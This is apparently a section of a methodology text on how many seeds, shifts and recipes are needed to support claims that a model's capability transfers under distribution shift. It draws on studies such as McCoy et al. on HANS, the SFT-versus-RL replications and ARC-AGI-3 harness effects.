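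### An order for the tests

Testers can start with the cheapest tests and compare each score with the original model's:

1. **Short tasks.** Score both the probabilities of the options and written answers, and rotate the options. If the format is the problem, repair it first, or it will lower the later scores too.
2. **Recall.** Use random key–value pairs and random strings to copy, and increase their number or length until the model fails. Natural text is less suitable because a model can guess part of it.
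3. **Long context.** Put the necessary facts further back than any window that the conversion kept, and include lengths beyond those in training. Add tasks with long answers, where the model has to continue from its own output.
4. **Composition.** Use held-out combinations that compute new functions, such as Pruthi and colleagues' string operations. If the model failed the recall test, supply the intermediate results again at each step. Otherwise a forgotten result will look like a failure to compose.
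5. **Ablation of the new part.** Switch off the new component and repeat the recall, long-context and composition tests, then do the same with the component that the conversion kept. If a score stays the same without the new component, that component did not earn it.

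## Deciding how many shifts, runs and seeds a claim needs

A converted model that passes all five of these tests has passed them once, with one training recipe, usually one seed, and one version of each shift. This is weak evidence of robust transfer, because the next model from the same recipe may fail. The more scores vary between seeds, recipes and shifts, the weaker the evidence is, and experimenters can estimate all three kinds of variation.

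### Runs that tie in-distribution and differ under shift

The best-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting values of a small output layer and the order of the training examples.

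On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shared words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. These are the results for three kinds of HANS sentence where the right answer is "not implied", and where guessing would score 50%:

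| Kind of sentence | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| The first sentence contains a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| The first sentence is passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

A researcher with one run could have reported complete failure or modest success on swapped sentences, but any of the 100 runs would have led to the same verdict on passives. The number of seeds therefore has to suit the shifted test. A noise floor measured on ordinary sentences would have been far too low for the first two rows. The noise floor in the 2026 study of transformer modifications came from standard benchmarks, so it may also be too low for shifted tests.

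The average may also be close to the scores of only a few runs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the better and worse runs lie in separate basins of the loss. Within a basin, one network's weights can be changed into another's without the loss rising much. The runs had thus settled on different kinds of solution, so plotting every score is more informative than reporting a mean.

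In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many models with about the same in-distribution performance. An in-distribution test can only establish that a model's expected error on the training distribution is close to the lowest the pipeline could achieve. If the models that meet this standard behave differently on shifted data, arbitrary choices such as the seed decide which behaviour the developer gets. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

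They distinguish it from structural failure, where a model does better on the training data by relying on a misleading cue, such as the ink marks that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they thought were cancerous.

Running several seeds helps to tell the two apart. If every seed fails, as on the passives, the cause probably lies in the data or the architecture, and more seeds won't help. If results vary widely between seeds, the training data don't determine how the model generalises. A developer can then add examples that do, or pick the run that does best under shift. A test used to pick a run can't also give a fair score for it, so the chosen model needs a new test.

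### Pretraining seeds and larger models

McCoy and colleagues suspected that their models would have differed even more if each had been pretrained separately. Yang and Park (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* with 278 small transformers that differed only in their pretraining seed. The pretraining data described 5,175 cities through statements such as the distance between two of them, but never gave their coordinates. Fine-tuning then taught the models to find the angle between two lines, each connecting two cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test examples mixed the two groups.

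The final pretraining losses lay within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Choosing models by pretraining loss would not have helped find them, because the 27 models with the lowest loss included two of the 15, about as many as expected by chance. An experimenter with five seeds would have had a 24% chance of including at least one of the 15 (1 − (263/278)⁵).

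Yang and Park also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models of middling quality. Repeating only the fine-tuning therefore usually misses the larger source of variation, because 14 fine-tuning runs on one public model still sample a single pretraining run. The reported accuracies are optimistic because they are peaks during fine-tuning, which can be identified only with the shifted test data, but this applies to all the models.

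Training two poor models to copy a good model's internal states raised their accuracy on the mixed test to 28% and 27%, but training them to copy its predictions did not help. This supports the explanation that the models differed in their internal map of the cities. Yang and Park also found that copying internal states helped language models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but they measured the large spread between seeds only in the small synthetic models.

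Few studies compare larger models across several seeds because of the cost, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. *PRIOR* (2026) does this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. It compares two sets of preparatory training data, with three seeds of reinforcement learning for each. The standard deviation between seeds over all test questions was 0.19 points for one set and 1.08 for the other. It reached 3.36 on CharXiv, a test of reading charts. The better set led by 2.1 points overall and scored higher in every run, but a t-test that allows for the unequal spreads gives a p-value of about 0.07. These spreads are much smaller than BERT's on HANS, but the tests are general benchmarks and don't isolate a skill that the training data leave open.

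Published error bars often cover only the choice of test items. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its fine-tuning with new seeds and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, so it had been reporting differences too small for its method to detect.

The measured noise floor can be wrong. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the starting values but was not passed to the code that shuffles the data. All three runs therefore saw the examples in the same order, and the reported spread is a lower bound. Experimenters can check for this by comparing the first few batches of two runs.

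A small test set can make equally good models score differently, because they get different items right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this effect from real differences between models, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and the larger BERT-large. The observed standard deviations in score were 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. With unlimited test data, they would have been an estimated 0.21 and 2.08. The limited test set therefore caused about 93% of the variance for BERT-base and 14% for BERT-large. More test items would have removed most of the spread for BERT-base, but BERT-large needed more seeds.

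### A crossed design with two optimisers

To find out whether a capability survives a change of optimiser under shift, the experimenter needs a *crossed design*, which combines every version of one factor with every version of the other. In this invented example, the factors are the optimiser and the test data:

| | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 90% | 76% | 14 points |
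| Muon | 90% | 67% | 23 points |

(The in-distribution accuracies are equal so that the falls are comparable.)

The falls differ by 9 points. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 6 points under shift, and each optimiser has five seeds. The standard error of the difference is then

SE = σ · √(2/n) = 6 × √(2/5) = 3.8 points

With ten runs in total, the 95% interval is 9 ± 2.31 × 3.8, or 0.2 to 17.8 points. Its lower end is barely above zero, so the experiment supports the claim that Muon's fall is larger but gives little idea of how much larger.

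With one seed each, the standard error is 6 × √2 = 8.5 points, almost as large as the difference. If the true difference were 9 points, about one in seven experiments would rank the optimisers the wrong way round. A single run gives no estimate of the spread, so the tester would not know how likely this error was.

Both calculations ignore noise in the in-distribution scores. If that noise were independent and had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error with five seeds would still round to 3.8. In-distribution noise matters more when it is closer in size to the noise under shift.

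A rough formula helps to choose the number of seeds in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level, each optimiser needs about

n ≈ 16 · (σ/Δ)²

seeds. For a 9-point difference and a standard deviation of 6, this gives seven, or eight after allowing for the fact that the tester must estimate the standard deviation. Five seeds would miss the difference about 45% of the time. For McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences, with a standard deviation of 17 points, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 46 runs per method.

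To claim that the capability *survives* the change, the tester should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and show that the 95% interval excludes it. If the falls differed by only 2 points in the same experiment, the interval would run from about −7 to 11 points, which doesn't rule out a serious loss. If a loss of 5 points would matter and the true difference is zero, about 13 seeds per optimiser make the interval narrow enough, but a tester who wants to be fairly sure of success needs more.

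Using the same starting values and data order for both optimisers can reduce the noise, but only if a seed that does well with one optimiser also tends to do well with the other. Yang and Park's results make this seem less likely. When they paired the starting values from each of ten runs with the data orders from the others, a run's original score didn't predict how well its starting values did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting values.

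### Twenty runs on one shift or on five

Seeds are only one source of variation. A model may lose 5 points at one new hospital and 20 at another, and no number of seeds at the first hospital will reveal that. If τ is the standard deviation between shifts and σ the one between seeds, then the average over s shifts with k seeds each has a standard error of

SE = √(τ²/s + σ²/(s·k))

Suppose τ is 8 points, σ is 3, and the budget allows 20 runs (again invented figures):

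| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One shift, 20 seeds | √(64/1 + 9/20) | 8.0 points |
| Five shifts, four seeds each | √(64/5 + 9/20) | 3.6 points |
| 20 shifts, one seed each | √(64/20 + 9/20) | 1.9 points |

An error bar based on the 20 scores from the one-shift design would be about twelve times too small for a claim about new shifts in general. The scores lie close together, which makes this design look the most precise, but their error bar of 3/√20 ≈ 0.7 points is correct only for the one shift tested.

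The formula assumes new training runs for each shift, but you can often test the same models on every shift. Testing four models on all five shifts gives a standard error of 3.6 to 3.9 points, depending on whether a seed that does well on one shift also does well on the others. That is almost as low as the standard error from 20 separate runs, at a fifth of the training cost. Adding shifts is therefore usually a better use of money than training more models, until labelled data become the main constraint.

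The formula also assumes that the shifts are a random sample of those the claim covers. Five hospitals that bought the same scanner count as fewer than five independent shifts. A good average can also hide a complete failure at one hospital, so the test report should include the result for the worst shift.

The same reasoning applies to recipes. Two optimisers are a small sample, and the conflicting studies of Muon each covered only a few kinds of shift and model.

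### One claim through its replications

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model with 11 billion parameters. Both methods started from the same briefly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation.

One task was a card game in which the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to navigate a city, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the rule.

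| Test with the new rule | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

(The card scores are the share of games solved. The navigation scores are the share of correct steps.)

The error bars account for the number of test items but not for variation between training runs. Seed noise could plausibly explain a gain of 3 points in the card game, but it is very unlikely to explain a fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. In another test, set in new cities, RL raised the score from 16.7% to 77.8% and SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test had only 18 routes, so the scores correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes, and the apparent harm from SFT is a difference of one route.

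Later researchers reproduced the pattern, but when they changed conditions that Chu and colleagues had held fixed, they found that the result depended on several of them.

Comparing RL and SFT only at the end of training does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of when training stopped. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reproduces RL's advantage on three tasks, then examines the whole course of training. RL restored ability lost during SFT, but only when it started from SFT checkpoints between steps 420 and 1,200. Chu and colleagues had also found that RL could not rescue a badly overfitted model. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) avoids confusing the method with the stopping point by comparing models that have memorised the training problems equally well, for example when each solves 60% of them.

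**How varied the prompts are.** Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure in the card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told them to answer with numbers instead. Accuracy soon fell to almost zero. But when Lin and colleagues scored the answers by the old words, the models did nearly as well as in training. The models could still solve the puzzle but ignored the new instruction. The instructions had never varied during training. SFT models handled new words much better when the training prompts used randomly chosen action words.

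Chu and colleagues had blamed the training method because SFT also failed when the examples contained mistakes and corrections. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) repeats this argument. But those examples varied in their solutions, and Lin and colleagues' result suggests that the instructions needed to vary.

**How many answers the model sees.** Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on 12 other reasoning tasks. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on the same questions did worse, but it saw one answer per question while RL saw eight. Hou and colleagues then matched the two more closely:

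| What SFT has in common with RL | Training examples | Other reasoning tasks, compared with RL |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | About 15,000 | Worse |
| The number of correct answers | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| The number of answers, right or wrong | About 138,000 | About equal |
| The same number, with 10% from a second model | About 138,000 | Better |

Some of the original gap may come from the answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, one SFT model scored 1.1%, far below chance, so it probably gave many answers in a form the scoring program could not read. With RL, the score on this exam rose from 9.2% to 45.7%, which alone accounts for 3 of RL's 10 points of average gain.

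Neither reply shows that developers can do without RL, because the best SFT models in both studies were trained at least partly on answers from an RL-trained model. Hou and colleagues also used only Qwen models, a family in which even random rewards have produced large gains, so their result needs to be tested in another family.

RL also beat SFT in legal translation in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), which cites similar results for document classification and for medical questions, where RL led by 8 points on shifted data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better in models that handle images, but attributes this to the data and tries to close the gap by filtering that data. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), many comparisons also measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is separate from whether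 it gains new ones that generalise.

The narrow finding that SFT on a limited set of examples with a fixed prompt can fail badly when the rules change has held up well. The general claim in Chu and colleagues' title has not, because more varied prompts or more answers remove much of the gap, and sometimes all of it. The useful replications showed this by changing the training data, and repeating the original experiment with 20 seeds would not have revealed it.

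### Two scores for one model on the same day

Even with the same model and test items, a score can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

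| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both are measured at the maximum setting and 45 points when both are measured at the high setting.

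ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other to measure what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI cited the 99.9% at the model's launch as evidence that it had reached the benchmark's ceiling. Many reports then mixed the two harnesses by comparing that figure with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet made this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, the newer model scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over 7.8%. The older model's score was also sensitive to the test setup, as the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates.

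Anyone claiming transfer should therefore list the harness among the things that stay fixed. If the claim is about the model rather than one product, the test needs at least two harnesses.

### When full crossing costs too much

Two optimisers, three architectures, two training sets and five seeds require 60 training runs. A tester who can afford 20 could spend them in this order:

1. Train the standard recipe with five seeds and test it on every available shift. This provides the noise floor and the spread between shifts.
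2. Make each change on its own, with three seeds each. The second optimiser, the two other architectures and the second training set need 12 runs.
3. Use the last three runs for the combination of changes that seems most likely to fail.

If the claim is that the capability holds for *every* recipe, the third step should come first, because one reproducible failure refutes the claim and makes the other runs unnecessary.

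Changing one thing at a time can mislead when the factors interact. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, for example, starting from maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, reducing the effort to "low" lowers the score by 0.6 points and switching to the Standard harness lowers it by 35.9. If the two effects added up, the model would score about 62% with both changes, but it scored 17.5%. The last three runs in the list are meant to detect such an interaction, though they can detect only one.

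Public collections of models allow a tester to measure the spread on a new shift without training anything. McCoy and colleagues released all 100 of their models, and the Pythia models that Yang and Park used come in versions with different pretraining seeds.

Small models can be used instead of large ones to find errors in the test, discover which factors interact, or refute a claim about all transformers. They are less useful for predicting the size of an effect. For example, Muon's speed advantage shrank as models grew, and HybridNorm failed in a larger model.

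A tester also can't assume that variation between seeds will be the same at the target size as in small models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of the smallest never did. In fine-tuned BERT models, the larger model varied more, with an estimated spread ten times as large for BERT-large as for BERT-base. It is therefore worth doing two or three runs at the target size, even if all the other runs use small models. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that predictions of rare words agreed less across seeds than predictions of common ones, so an overall measure of agreement may miss disagreement on a rare skill.

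### Wording that fits the evidence

The wording of a claim can indicate how much testing supports it. The minimum numbers here are suggestions, and a test whose results vary widely between seeds needs more than the minimum.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Worked once" | One recipe, one seed, one shift |
| "Worked repeatedly on this shift" | At least five seeds, with every score reported |
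| "Worked on the shifts tested" | Several seeds on at least five shifts from different sources, with the worst shift reported |
| "Survived a change of optimiser" (or of architecture or harness) | A crossed design with each version tuned, and an interval that excludes any loss larger than a margin chosen in advance |
| "Holds across the tested range" | Several shifts crossed with several recipes, including combinations of changes; no average below the refuting score; confirmation by a second group; a list of everything in the range |

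Even the second grade uses the word "repeatedly" rather than "reliably", because a few successful seeds can't rule out a high failure rate. If five seeds out of five succeed, the recipe could still fail in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Twenty successes out of 20 lower that limit to 14%. Where one bad model could do serious harm, the developer should test the specific model it will deploy, because a recipe with a good record can still produce a bad model.

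Chu and colleagues' result falls between the grades. They tested several shifts in rules and appearance, but on only two tasks, with one base model and no error bars across seeds. An accurate title would have been "RL kept its advantage under the rule changes tested, in one model and with a fixed SFT prompt", and the later papers would have extended that claim instead of disputing it.
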